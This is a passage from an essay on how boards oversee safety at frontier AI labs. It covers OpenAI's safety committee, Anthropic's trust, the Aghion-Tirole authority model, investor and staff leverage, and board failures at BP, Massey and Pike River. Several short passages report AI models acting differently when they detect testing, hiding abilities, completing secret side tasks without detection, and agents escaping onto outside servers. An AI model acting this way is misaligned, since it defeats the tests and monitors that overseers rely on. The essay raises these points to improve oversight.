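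There is much less evidence that the trust has changed what Anthropic did with a model. Trustees reportedly encouraged the company to limit its release of Mythos, one of its most capable models. Anthropic did limit the release, but executives may have already favored doing so. An account of what management had planned before the trustees spoke would help show whether they influenced the decision. Anthropic also has more reason to publicize the times it followed the trust's advice than the times it did not.

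Former trustees have spoken well of the company. When Zachary Robinson left the trust in January 2026, he said in a statement published by Anthropic that the company remained "in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission." His opinion deserves some weight because he had seen far more than any outside critic. But people rarely criticize an organization in the press release about their departure, and praise for Anthropic's leaders doesn't show whether the trust can overrule them. An example of the trustees disagreeing with those leaders and getting their way would be more useful.

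The trustees could supply that evidence without revealing secrets. They could report each year how often they received advance notice of a major action, how often they objected, and whether the company changed its plans. They could also explain what they advised before Anthropic changed its scaling policy in February 2026 and during its dispute with the Pentagon. Kolter's testimony about two delays provides at least some such evidence for OpenAI's SSC.

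## Can part-time directors learn enough to judge a safety decision?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and Anthropic's trust can replace most of the company's board. But the members of both bodies have other jobs, and most of what they know about a model comes from the company that built it. A worrying test result has to pass through several groups before directors discuss it, and by then it can be lost or out of date.

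### From a test result to a board meeting

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes how safety findings could reach OpenAI's board as of October 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided which cases to send to company leaders and the board.

Staff can't tell directors about problems they haven't noticed themselves. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the company's 186-page account of its models' risks, mentions an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous chemical and biological content. Anthropic did not notice the gap during those months, so even a completely honest briefing would have left it out.

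Other problems can reach the safety group but never the board. Caputo points out that if OpenAI's testers saw a danger and the Safety Advisory Group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, they rotated every year, and no written rule protected them from removal. The board was therefore relying on people chosen by the executive it was supposed to oversee.

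Summaries lose information too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* raised the company's rating for the risk of misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It kept the rating for automated AI research at "low", but noted that the company held this view with less conviction. Models now score too high on the company's best tests for those tests to measure further gains. A director who saw only the ratings would notice the change in misalignment risk but miss the company's reduced confidence about automated research.

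The report was also a month out of date when it came out on August 14, since it covered events only up to July 15. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. In July, OpenAI's agents went from crashing an internal server to running code at Hugging Face in a week.

Some directors told the executive search firm Spencer Stuart (2024) that management presentations take up much of their board meetings and that the most important topics get a short slot at the end. Even so, 74 percent of those surveyed thought their meetings were long enough. They may be right, but it is hard for directors to notice when they haven't been told something.

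### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as management, each try to learn which of several projects is best. If the board finds out, it picks its own favorite. If only management finds out, it proposes the project it likes best, and the board, having no better information, approves it.

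When the board has formal authority, its expected payoff is:

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

B is the value to the board of its preferred project. E is the probability that the board becomes informed, and e is the probability that management does. α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests match, so the board gets αB on average when management's preferred project goes ahead. The last term, g(E), is the burden on the board of the effort to learn.

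Suppose the board becomes informed 10 percent of the time and management 90 percent, and that α is 0.6. The board makes its own choice in 10 percent of cases. It approves management's proposal in 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), and nothing happens in the other 9 percent because neither side knows enough. Before the cost of effort, the board's payoff is 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.6, or about 0.59 of B. Although the board has all the formal authority, management has real authority about eight times as often as the board does.

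Making the board better informed may improve the payoff only slightly, because managers who expect the board to overrule them have less reason to investigate. If the board's chance of being informed, E, rises to 30 percent and nothing else changes, the payoff rises from 0.586 to about 0.68. But with a simple cost function for managers' effort, their own chance of being informed, e, falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The payoff is then only 0.594, so more than nine-tenths of the gain disappears.

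This result shouldn't worry supporters of oversight too much. Aghion and Tirole note that the effect reverses when both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, and closer checking then makes the agent behave better. Much of safety oversight involves checks of this kind, such as whether the required monitors were running. The loss of initiative matters more for open-ended work, such as inventing a test for an ability that nobody has measured.

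An uninformed board also has more power than the basic model suggests. In that model, the board approves proposals blindly only because management's preferred option is never worse for the board than doing nothing. Approving a dangerous AI model could be much worse. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one option would harm the principal (here, the board) and the agent (management) has "hard" information, which the principal can verify. The principal can then refuse approval until the agent has ruled out the harmful option. The SSC seems to do something similar when it asks for more data before a final review. This works only if directors will treat silence or a vague answer as a reason to say no.

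Part-time directors are likely to learn less when a decision is urgent. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the sooner a product will become obsolete, the less time the principal spends investigating it before approving it. AI labs face similar pressure to release a model while it still leads. Aghion and Tirole also say that directors who wait for the papers before getting involved usually have to approve the annual report. They suggest that an agent might deliberately delay a proposal the principal would dislike, so a committee that receives a release paper two days before the vote has some reason to postpone the vote.

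### Why a watchdog may hear less

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argue in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) that a chief executive may share less information with a more independent board. Boards both advise and monitor chief executives. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but also makes it easier for the board to impose a different decision, which a more independent board is more likely to do. A board that is told less advises and monitors badly, so shareholders sometimes do better with a friendlier board that learns more.

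In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent volunteers information only if his chance of being informed is smaller than the share of his possible benefit that he can expect when the principal gets her way. If managers are informed 90 percent of the time and expect to get half of their possible benefit when a well-informed board decides, they gain by withholding information from the board.

A government director told to put public safety first might therefore get less detailed board papers than an ordinary director. So might the rest of the board, since directors normally receive the same papers. Executives could save frank conversation for phone calls with friendlier directors. Survey answers are partly consistent with this. Directors who see themselves mainly as monitors report taking less part in boardroom discussion than those whom the chief executive often asks for advice. But the answers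 don't show whether the monitoring role or the lower participation came first. Chief executives may also withhold information from boards that include employees. OpenAI's directors complained in 2023 that the chief executive had kept things from them, although three of the six worked for the company.

In the model, chief executives choose what to disclose. Rules can narrow that choice. For example, the SSC chair has a right to the company's board papers. But it is easier to write a rule that gives directors documents than one that makes an executive mention a private doubt.

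Adams and Ferreira also compare single boards with two-tier systems, in which one board advises and another supervises. In a two-tier system, a tougher supervisory board does no harm, because the chief executive can still confide in the advisory board. This is a reason to put watchdogs on a separate body such as the SSC rather than on the company's main board. The benefit is smaller if the same people sit on both, as most of OpenAI's directors do.

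### A year of a director's time

Spencer Stuart found that US public company directors spent an average of 242 hours a year on a board, and private company directors 148. Those hours include meetings, travel, preparation, and conversations with managers and other directors. Fortune (2025) cites a National Association of Corporate Directors figure of nearly 90 hours a year in board meetings alone. The surveys differ, but together they suggest that a public company director spends roughly 150 hours a year on board work outside those meetings.

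Anthropic describes a model's tests and safeguards in a system card. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to at least 210 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 had appeared on June 30, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9. These releases came about nine weeks apart, or nearly six a year, and the company released other models as well.

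The time budget below assumes six cards of 210 pages, two risk reports of 186 pages, and a reading speed of three minutes a page, which is fast for technical material.

| Use of time | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Total for a public company director | 242 |
| Board meetings | 90 |
| Reading six system cards | 63 |
| Reading two risk reports | 19 |
| Left for travel, committees, finance, pay, strategy and everything else | 70 |

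A diligent director could just about finish the reading. A director who worked the private company average of 148 hours could not, because 90 hours of meetings would leave only 58, which is too few. These numbers are rough, and an earlier Spencer Stuart survey, with only 95 replies, put the public company average at 321 hours. Directors also don't need to read every page about coding benchmarks. But the time estimate leaves out the harder work of checking whether a test was well designed or asking an engineer about an odd result.

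Some decisions also arrive faster than directors' average hours suggest. On August 18, OpenAI announced its preliminary finding that its Astra model might have critical cyber abilities, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and confirmed that it was the company's first model at that level. At 242 hours a year, a director would work fewer than 11 hours in those 16 days. The SSC may have heard earlier, and directors can make more time in a crisis, but most of them have another organization to run.

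### Harder than reading accounts

Directors of banks and drug companies also rely on long technical reports. Several problems are worse at an AI lab.

If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, the test gives its developers little evidence of how it will behave later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common, and models' hidden abilities stronger, than the company believes. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 says the model is among the most capable the company has tested at completing secret side tasks without detection, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. According to Gonzales's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged a similar problem with Astra's written reasoning. Some of the information that looks hard (verifiable) in Aghion and Tirole's terms is therefore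 softer than it seems.

Many results also lack a clear pass mark. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data but decides largely by intuition whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. In one exercise, expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model fell short of the threshold and thinks most such decisions turn out well, but he asks what number would have changed the answer. A director could and should ask that question before the tests begin, even without scientific training.

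The thresholds can change. Anthropic's trigger for novel weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new wording may well track the danger better, but a director comparing this year's verdict with last year's has to know that the threshold changed.

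A committee that schedules its meetings around model releases will also tend to hear late about risks from internal use. A system card comes out when a model is released, and staff may have been using the model for weeks by then. Anthropic's risk reports cover review before internal use, but they come out about every six months. Not For Private Gain observes that OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework applies to internal use, while its newer Frontier Governance Framework mostly concerns models that customers can use.

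Most of the people who could explain the evidence behind a safety decision work at the labs. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Someone with recent experience of training frontier models has usually worked for one of the few companies that do it, and may still own shares in that company or hope to return. It is therefore hard for a board to find a director who is both independent and current in their knowledge, though finding someone with one of these qualities is fairly easy.

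### What would help, and what it would cost

Hiring full-time staff is probably the best use of money. One employee working 2,000 hours a year puts in as much time as eight average directors. Two or three engineers could read everything, repeat selected tests and tell the committee which ten pages matter. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has no publicly known staff of this kind.

The evidence that this would work is indirect. For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed an internal Stress-Testing Team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the text it had removed from the public version and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. So a lab can let a second group challenge its risk assessment. The Stress-Testing Team belonged to the company, however, and engineers might speak less freely to colleagues who report to directors. The committee's staff would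 also be another filter between the directors and the evidence, though the directors would at least have chosen them.

A safety chief or internal auditor who reports to the committee would see more of what happens inside the company. Caputo suggests that OpenAI's board should ratify appointments to the Safety Advisory Group, that the group's members should be protected from removal, and that their money should come from a fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth. His model is the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms. He concedes that his proposal would create friction and divert resources, and he has no example of a lab that has tried it.

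Accounting is a closer precedent. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed in 2002 after several corporate frauds, the audit committee of a listed company hires and oversees the outside auditor, receives confidential complaints from employees about accounting, and can hire advisers at the company's expense. As a listed company, Anthropic now has to give its audit committee these powers, but the Act requires nothing similar for the committee that oversees the company's models.

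An auditor seems a better source of information for the board than a safety chief, because a safety chief who approves releases would be judging their own decisions when reporting on whether the approvals were sound. Having an auditor sample past decisions adds almost no delay, while requiring the auditor to sign off before each release could add days or weeks.

Direct access to documents, employees and evaluators is a relatively inexpensive way for part-time directors to learn about a safety decision. Helen Toner caught an error about GPT-4's safety approvals by asking for the paperwork. Outside evaluators can investigate in more depth. For its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR used five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Directors could meet such evaluators without executives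 in the room.

The Next Web found that Anthropic's trust can already demand an external review of the company's risk reports but had not asked for one of the August report. Mowshowitz thinks it should next time. A review lasting several weeks would suit a six-monthly report better than an urgent release, and staff may write more guardedly for outside readers. Managers may also resent directors who call their engineers directly, but a standing rule that any director may talk to any employee would make such calls more routine.

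Whistleblowing helps when an employee knows something is wrong and managers won't pass it on. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks from retaliation. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least every quarter. Quarterly sharing can help directors spot a pattern of concealment, but it is far too slow for a test that resumes in three days, so urgent reports need a direct route to the committee's chair. Employees also can't report problems they don't recognize. According to Not For Private Gain, the OpenAI team that saw the agents' message board in May did not understand its significance at the time. A hotline would have received no report about it, but an engineer on the committee's staff might have asked about it.

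Directors already seek advice on their own. Larcker, Miles and colleagues (2026), in *When Directors Need Direction*, surveyed 79 directors and found that 86 percent consult informal advisers, typically three to five people. These advisers are most often directors of other companies or former colleagues, and 71 percent of directors had relied on such advisers for more than ten years. Larcker and colleagues warn that a stable circle of friends can reinforce existing beliefs, leak secrets and cause friction with the rest of the board. Such a circle is also unlikely to include anyone who can tell whether a model was hiding an ability.

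A safety committee would do better with paid technical advisers who are bound to confidentiality. The committee should choose them itself and let them see the raw test results, or they will only be reviewing the company's summary. It would also want to bar them from working for rival labs, which would rule out some of the most knowledgeable people.

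## Can directors hold out against investors, staff and customers?

A well-informed director with a legal right to say no may still be unable to use it. A frontier AI lab depends on investors, scarce engineers, companies that supply computing power, and customers. Each can withdraw what it provides without having a vote on the board.

### What each group can withhold

Investors fund a growing lab in rounds, so they can attach conditions to the next round without having to win a vote. OpenAI used to cap its investors' profits. It decided to drop the cap at least partly because the Japanese investor SoftBank made new funding depend on the change, according to Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*.

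The threat is strongest when a company is short of money or buyers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on December 1 that OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected. A committee that halted a major release now would make that fundraising harder. Anthropic could more easily afford a halt, since by Mowshowitz's count it had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares in October.

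But Anthropic had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, by the same count. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put its future computing and infrastructure leases at $417 billion. Its cash would cover about a sixth of the $800 billion, so most of the money has to come from customers or new investors. Delaying a model reduces revenue but doesn't reduce these commitments.

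A supplier could also cut a lab off. Altman once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI's work, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review. A supplier that owns shares in the lab would damage its own investment by cutting it off, so it has more reason to use the threat to bargain, or to offer the lab's staff jobs, as Microsoft did in 2023.

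Engineers are hard to replace, and labs pay many of them partly in shares. An employee share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. When the board fired Altman between those two sales, investors considered marking the company's shares down to zero. The staff who demanded his return may well have been loyal to him, but they also stood to lose a lot of money.

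Customers usually leave more gradually. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the best models perform similarly and that free competitors are only a few months behind. If they are right, business customers could switch during a three-month delay, though the board would at least see them leaving.

### What a share offering changes

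Investors have the most leverage just before a company lists its shares, because the company needs them to buy. Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure hurt its valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). In September OpenAI ruled out listing in 2026, and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that the company was putting safety first. OpenAI can delay a model more easily without a listing date to protect. But investors are now less keen, so it also has a commercial reason to postpone the listing.

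After a company lists, unhappy stockholders can sell their shares to someone else but can't take their money back from the company. Anthropic has been in this position since November. The pressure then comes through the share price, because when it falls, the staff's shares lose value and the company raises less by issuing new shares. Staff can also see every day what a delay seems to cost them, and once they are free to sell, they can leave with cash.

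A listed company must also explain its risks to investors. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. Directors can expect lawsuits from stockholders over a badly explained delay.

### A bargaining example

Suppose a board wants to delay a model for three months. The delay would cost the company $3 billion in profit and, by the directors' estimate, prevent public harm worth $5 billion. If the staff walked out in protest, the company would lose another $20 billion.

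Directors who give all these sums equal weight see a gain of $2 billion from holding firm if nobody leaves. If p is the chance of a walkout, the expected gain in billions of dollars is 5 − 3 − 20p, which turns negative once p passes 10 percent. Even a board that held every vote would therefore yield to a threat that it thought the staff would probably not carry out.

Directors with a mission-only duty, like OpenAI's, would not count the company's losses. But a walkout could harm the mission if the staff finished the model at a rival that tested it less. If that added $10 billion of public harm, the result of holding firm would be 5 − 10p billion dollars, and the directors could hold out until p reached 50 percent.

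| Chance of a walkout | Result of holding firm, all sums counted | Result of holding firm, mission only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +$2 billion | +$5 billion |
| 5% | +$1 billion | +$4.5 billion |
| 10% | 0 | +$4 billion |
| 25% | −$3 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| 50% | −$8 billion | 0 |
| 75% | −$13 billion | −$2.5 billion |

Whether staff would really leave depends largely on what they expect their colleagues to do. Suppose an engineer owns shares worth $4 million and a rival offers her a package worth $3 million. She is better off staying if her colleagues stay, but if they all leave, her shares fall to $1 million and she is better off leaving too. She should accept the offer once she thinks the chance of a mass exit is above one in three. If the rival raises its offer to $3.7 million, that threshold falls to one in ten. The delay itself barely affects her decision. An open letter with hundreds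 of signatures can therefore turn a weak threat to leave into a real one, especially if another company has promised everyone a job.

Before refusing a release, the board also has to judge whether its refusal will last. Suppose a refusal that collapses within a week prevents no harm and costs $1 billion in disruption, while one that lasts brings a net benefit of $2 billion. Refusing is then worthwhile only if the chance of lasting is better than one in three. Directors who think their chances are lower will approve the release when management first asks, so the minutes will record an ordinary vote in favor.

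A board has a better chance of holding out if, before a delay begins, it secures enough cash to cover it and gives staff the evidence for it. OpenAI's directors failed to give staff the evidence for their decision to fire Sam Altman in 2023.

### Ben & Jerry's and the case for an override

Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Reiter, a researcher there, argue that mission-bound directors may give in to pressure from investors, staff and customers and do too little, as critics usually expect, but can also do too much. Their paper is about "self-appointed mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They know of only three companies where the guardians' mission conflicted sharply with profit from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that the guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI harmed or endangered investors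 and got the opposite of what they wanted.

The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker, in 2000. It agreed to an 11-seat board on which nine independent directors chose their own successors and Unilever filled the other two. The independent directors protected the social mission and the brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. For two decades the two sides settled disputes in private. According to the board, its objections in 2008 persuaded Unilever to keep a factory in Vermont open.

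In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew its Israeli manufacturer's license, because they objected to sales in the West Bank. At least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value, though it also released disappointing results around the same time. In June 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli manufacturer permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream there, against the directors' wishes.

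The directors sued, settled and sued again. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit that removed the chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, so only the owner's two appointees were left. The former directors are challenging these changes in court. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

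Fried and Reiter think that an investor override, which they call a "kill switch", makes such a breakdown less likely, because guardians will avoid extreme steps if they know that a large majority of investors can remove them. They doubt that investors would use the override when humanity was really at risk, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention. But they concede that the override makes guardians more likely to do too little.

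Fried and Reiter's evidence is thin because it consists of two breakdowns, and the second is open to dispute. They count the later departure of safety-minded researchers as a sign that firing Altman backfired, but some of those researchers might have left anyway. McDonnell and Rozenshtein cite fairly encouraging evidence from a larger group of foundation-owned companies, many of them Danish. These companies generally perform as well as ordinary ones, often with somewhat less risk. Fried and Reiter make the good point in reply that OpenAI's nonprofit may have to give up profit to fulfil its mission. The foundation behind the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, by contrast, needs the company's profits to pay for its own work, so it has little reason to fight investors.

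### Does an override defeat the purpose?

The Ben & Jerry's story can also support the opposite remedy, which is to give directors more protection. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues that the danger comes from an unchecked parent company whose motives differ from its subsidiary's. The Ben & Jerry's directors could object to a business decision, but Unilever had appointed the chief executive, and he rewrote their announcement to say that the ice cream would stay in Israel.

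An override is also most likely to matter in the cases where a lab needs independent directors. Investors and directors would probably agree about a model almost certain to cause a disaster. They are more likely to disagree about a very profitable model with a 5 percent chance of serious harm, and investors then have a financial reason to interpret the evidence optimistically. Fried told Fortune that guardians under an override "can't go too far". That is a serious drawback for the public, because directors who never go further than investors will tolerate add little protection. An override that took effect only after six months might be a reasonable compromise. Investors could still remove reckless guardians, but usually not in time to release the model in dispute.

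In May, Fried and Reiter described Anthropic's override as a power of investors, but it now seems to belong to the founders and employees. Outside investors still bought shares in November, which suggests that a fast-growing lab can raise money without giving them this power.

### Amoral drift

A company can also lose its mission without an open fight. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments "amoral drift". In their account, a bidder offers a high price for a company because it plans to drop a costly commitment. Each small stockholder knows that their shares won't decide the outcome, so even those who disapprove sell. Boards that fear such a bid drop the commitment before one arrives.

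Takeovers are a small danger at OpenAI and Anthropic, where a nonprofit and the founders hold the decisive votes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* instead locates the danger in "superstakeholders", the staff and suppliers a lab cannot do without and has also paid in shares. According to the paper, the labs may have guarded against the wrong group by weakening ordinary stockholders.

OpenAI's history fits this fairly well. In 2019 it removed from its mission statement a promise to work unconstrained by the need for financial return, and in 2025 it dropped the profit cap. Schneier and Sanders go further, writing that both labs were "co-opted by the same market incentives". That seems too strong as a claim about safety decisions, given that OpenAI paused its largest training run in August. The Harvard chapter also acknowledges that its account of the staff's motives in 2023 is speculation.

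### What the remedies leave untouched

Barring directors from owning shares removes a personal reason to approve a release, but it doesn't shield them from pressure by others. OpenAI's nonprofit directors apparently held little or no stock when they gave in to such pressure in 2023. The institution a director serves can also have a financial stake. The OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent of the company when it restructured in 2025, so a costly delay leaves the foundation with less money to give away. Anthropic's trust has no such stake.

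Fixed terms protect a director whom investors want to remove over one unpopular vote, but this protection fails if the owner can rewrite the terms, as Magnum did. Fixed terms don't stop directors from resigning under pressure.

Directors whose only duty is to the mission can ignore lost revenue, which helps them most against investors and customers. During the 2023 crisis, OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. That argument was legally reasonable, but it did not persuade the staff to stay.

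New stockholders can't vote the protection away if the approval rights survive a stock market listing. OpenAI's charter already lets holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the Foundation remove up to a third of the company's directors in a year, but the Foundation picks the replacements. The greater danger is that the Foundation will give up some of its rights in order to attract investors. The attorneys general would then have to be willing to refuse to allow the change.

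None of these remedies changes what the staff stand to lose. The Harvard chapter suggests share awards that grow if the company meets safety goals and shrink after accidents. But such awards usually pay out after about three years, and some dangers may take much longer to appear. Someone also has to measure safety, and the chapter favors an outside body like Anthropic's trust over a board that might itself drift away from safety.

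The chapter also considers special bonds, which would let a lab pay its staff and suppliers in cash. The lab would not have to repay one kind if it met its social goals. Another kind would turn into shares if the lab abandoned its mission, diluting the existing owners. Either would give owners a reason to defend the mission, but the lab would need lenders willing to accept a poor return. It would be hard to find enough of them to replace the $20 billion that OpenAI is now trying to raise.

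## Did board safety oversight work in oil, mining, aircraft and nuclear power?

Boards in older dangerous industries have overseen safety for decades, so their record gives some idea of what directors could do at an AI lab. The record is discouraging at first sight, because four large companies changed how their boards oversaw safety after a serious failure, and each later had another.

| Company | First failure | Change to the board | Later failure |
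|---|---|---|---|
| BP (oil) | Texas City refinery explosion, 2005: 15 deaths | An outside expert to advise the board, and a stronger safety committee | Deepwater Horizon blowout, 2010: 11 deaths |
| Massey Energy (coal) | Aracoma mine fire, 2006: 2 deaths | A safety committee, required by a 2008 lawsuit settlement | Upper Big Branch mine explosion, 2010: 29 deaths |
| Boeing (aircraft) | Two crashes of the 737 MAX | A board safety committee | Door-plug failure, 2024 |
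| TEPCO (nuclear power) | Fukushima accident, 2011 | State control, outside directors and a nuclear reform committee | Security failures at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant |

The later failures happened for different reasons, and those reasons matter more than the number of failures. BP's directors received poor information, while Massey's had ample warning but left the chief executive in place.

### BP: the wrong numbers reached the board

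The Texas City explosion on March 23, 2005, killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. It blamed failings at all levels of BP. At the agency's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Its 11 members included chemical engineers, a union safety official and a professor of system safety.

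The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's US refineries. It found that BP had confused personal safety with process safety. Personal safety concerns falls, vehicle accidents and other events that usually hurt one worker, while process safety concerns the leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once. BP had reduced its injury rate and took this as a sign that it was also controlling process safety risks.

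From 1999 to 2005, a BP board committee received annual management reports that covered process safety. But managers combined the information from the refineries as they passed it up, so by the time it reached the head of the refining and marketing business, it no longer showed figures for individual refineries. The panel found a "substantial gulf" between how well BP's safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked.

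One of the panel's ten recommendations was that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report to the board annually on BP's progress. The panel also said the board should report publicly on that progress. Separately, the Chemical Safety Board asked BP to appoint a non-executive director with professional experience of refineries and process safety, and to put that person on its board's safety committee.

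BP did much of this but did not appoint the director. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), BP hired an outside expert to advise the board for five years, created a senior executive committee on operational risk, expanded the role of the board's safety committee and began giving that committee quarterly safety indicators. The expert, Duane Wilson, was a retired refining executive who had served on the Baker Panel.

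On April 20, 2010, BP lost control of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosions and fire on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and seriously injured 17, and about 4 million barrels of oil and gas escaped, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2017). BP still had no independent director with a background in refineries and process safety, and none of the independent directors on its safety committee had worked in offshore drilling.

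BP's reforms mainly addressed the previous accident. The Baker Panel studied refineries, its monitor was to track progress there, and the board's expert had spent his career in refining. BP had also developed a broader system for managing risk, but the investigators found that the company had not applied it effectively at Macondo. The reforms may well have partly worked by making refineries safer, but they did not protect the crew of the Macondo drilling rig.

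The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considers it a legitimate but unsettled question whether a director with experience of drilling or refining would have made a difference. The quarterly indicators had gaps, and directors without that experience had to rely on BP's own employees to point them out. An experienced director might have noticed them. But people on the rig and engineers onshore had to interpret puzzling pressure readings on the day of the blowout, and no director would have heard about those readings in time.

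A director could have had more influence over what BP rewarded. Managers' performance contracts gave more weight to measures such as drilling speed than to safety, and the safety measures were mostly injury rates. Directors who understood process safety could have challenged those contracts years before the accident. The usual figures could reveal little about safety. In its annual report for 2009, for example, BP announced a 90 percent fall in major incidents but did not state how many there had been or whether they had a common cause.

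### Committees that seldom met

Transocean, the contractor that operated the Deepwater Horizon, had a board committee for health, safety and the environment. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, it met once in 2010, the year the rig sank, while the audit committee met 17 times.

Transocean's bonus plan for 2009 gave safety a weight of 20 percent, against 70 percent for financial results and 10 percent for building new rigs. A separate committee, responsible for executive pay, set the plan. Its safety measures were the injury rate, the potential severity of incidents, and dropped objects that could have caused a serious injury. None specifically measured the risk of a blowout. After the disaster, Transocean announced bonuses for its best year ever in safety, and the chief executive had to apologize. The bonuses were consistent with the formula, since the company's injury rate and severity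 score had been good.

The Pike River coal mine in New Zealand had a similar committee. In November 2010 a methane explosion killed 29 men there. The board's safety committee consisted of the chairman and a director trained as a mechanical engineer. Its rules required a meeting at least every six months, but it had not met for 13 months and had no meetings planned for 2011. Nobody had specifically asked it to look at catastrophic risks.

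The directors of Pike River, a coal mine in New Zealand, did not know that a survey for the company's insurers had warned of a methane explosion. Managers had assured them that methane was more of a nuisance than a serious problem. None of the six directors had worked in underground coal mining, and the chairman knew metal mining, which has different hazards. The company was also borrowing heavily to open its only mine, and a Royal Commission concluded that financial and production pressures had distracted the board. An AI lab between funding rounds faces much the same pressures.

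These two cases suggest some simple questions outsiders can ask about any board committee, namely how often it meets, whether its mandate covers catastrophes, who sets executives' bonuses and whether any member has worked with the hazard it oversees. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes enough for outsiders to answer all of these questions about its safety committee.

### Massey: the board knew and left the chief executive alone

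Massey Energy was the sixth-largest coal producer in the United States. *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (Strine, 2011), a Delaware opinion on whether to block the company's sale, describes Massey's history. Strine was ruling before a trial, so he gives the facts he thought a trial would probably confirm.

In 2008 Massey pleaded guilty to criminal charges over the Aracoma fire. That year it also settled a lawsuit in which stockholders accused its directors of failing to make the company obey safety and environmental laws. The settlement required a board committee on safety and the environment that would report quarterly to the full board on compliance with mine safety law. Massey's directors also commissioned a program to find and remove hazards.

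Even so, federal inspectors issued Massey more citations each year from 2005 to 2009, when citations and orders totaled 10,653. The trend was visible without specialist knowledge, and a committee that reported on compliance every quarter could hardly have missed it.

The board never focused on Don Blankenship, who had run Massey since 2000 and made large and small decisions about individual mines. In 2005 he told mine superintendents to ignore requests to do anything other than "run coal", including requests to build overcasts, which are part of mine ventilation. Days later he wrote that he had not meant to put profit ahead of safety. He also argued publicly that the company understood miners' safety better than the government did.

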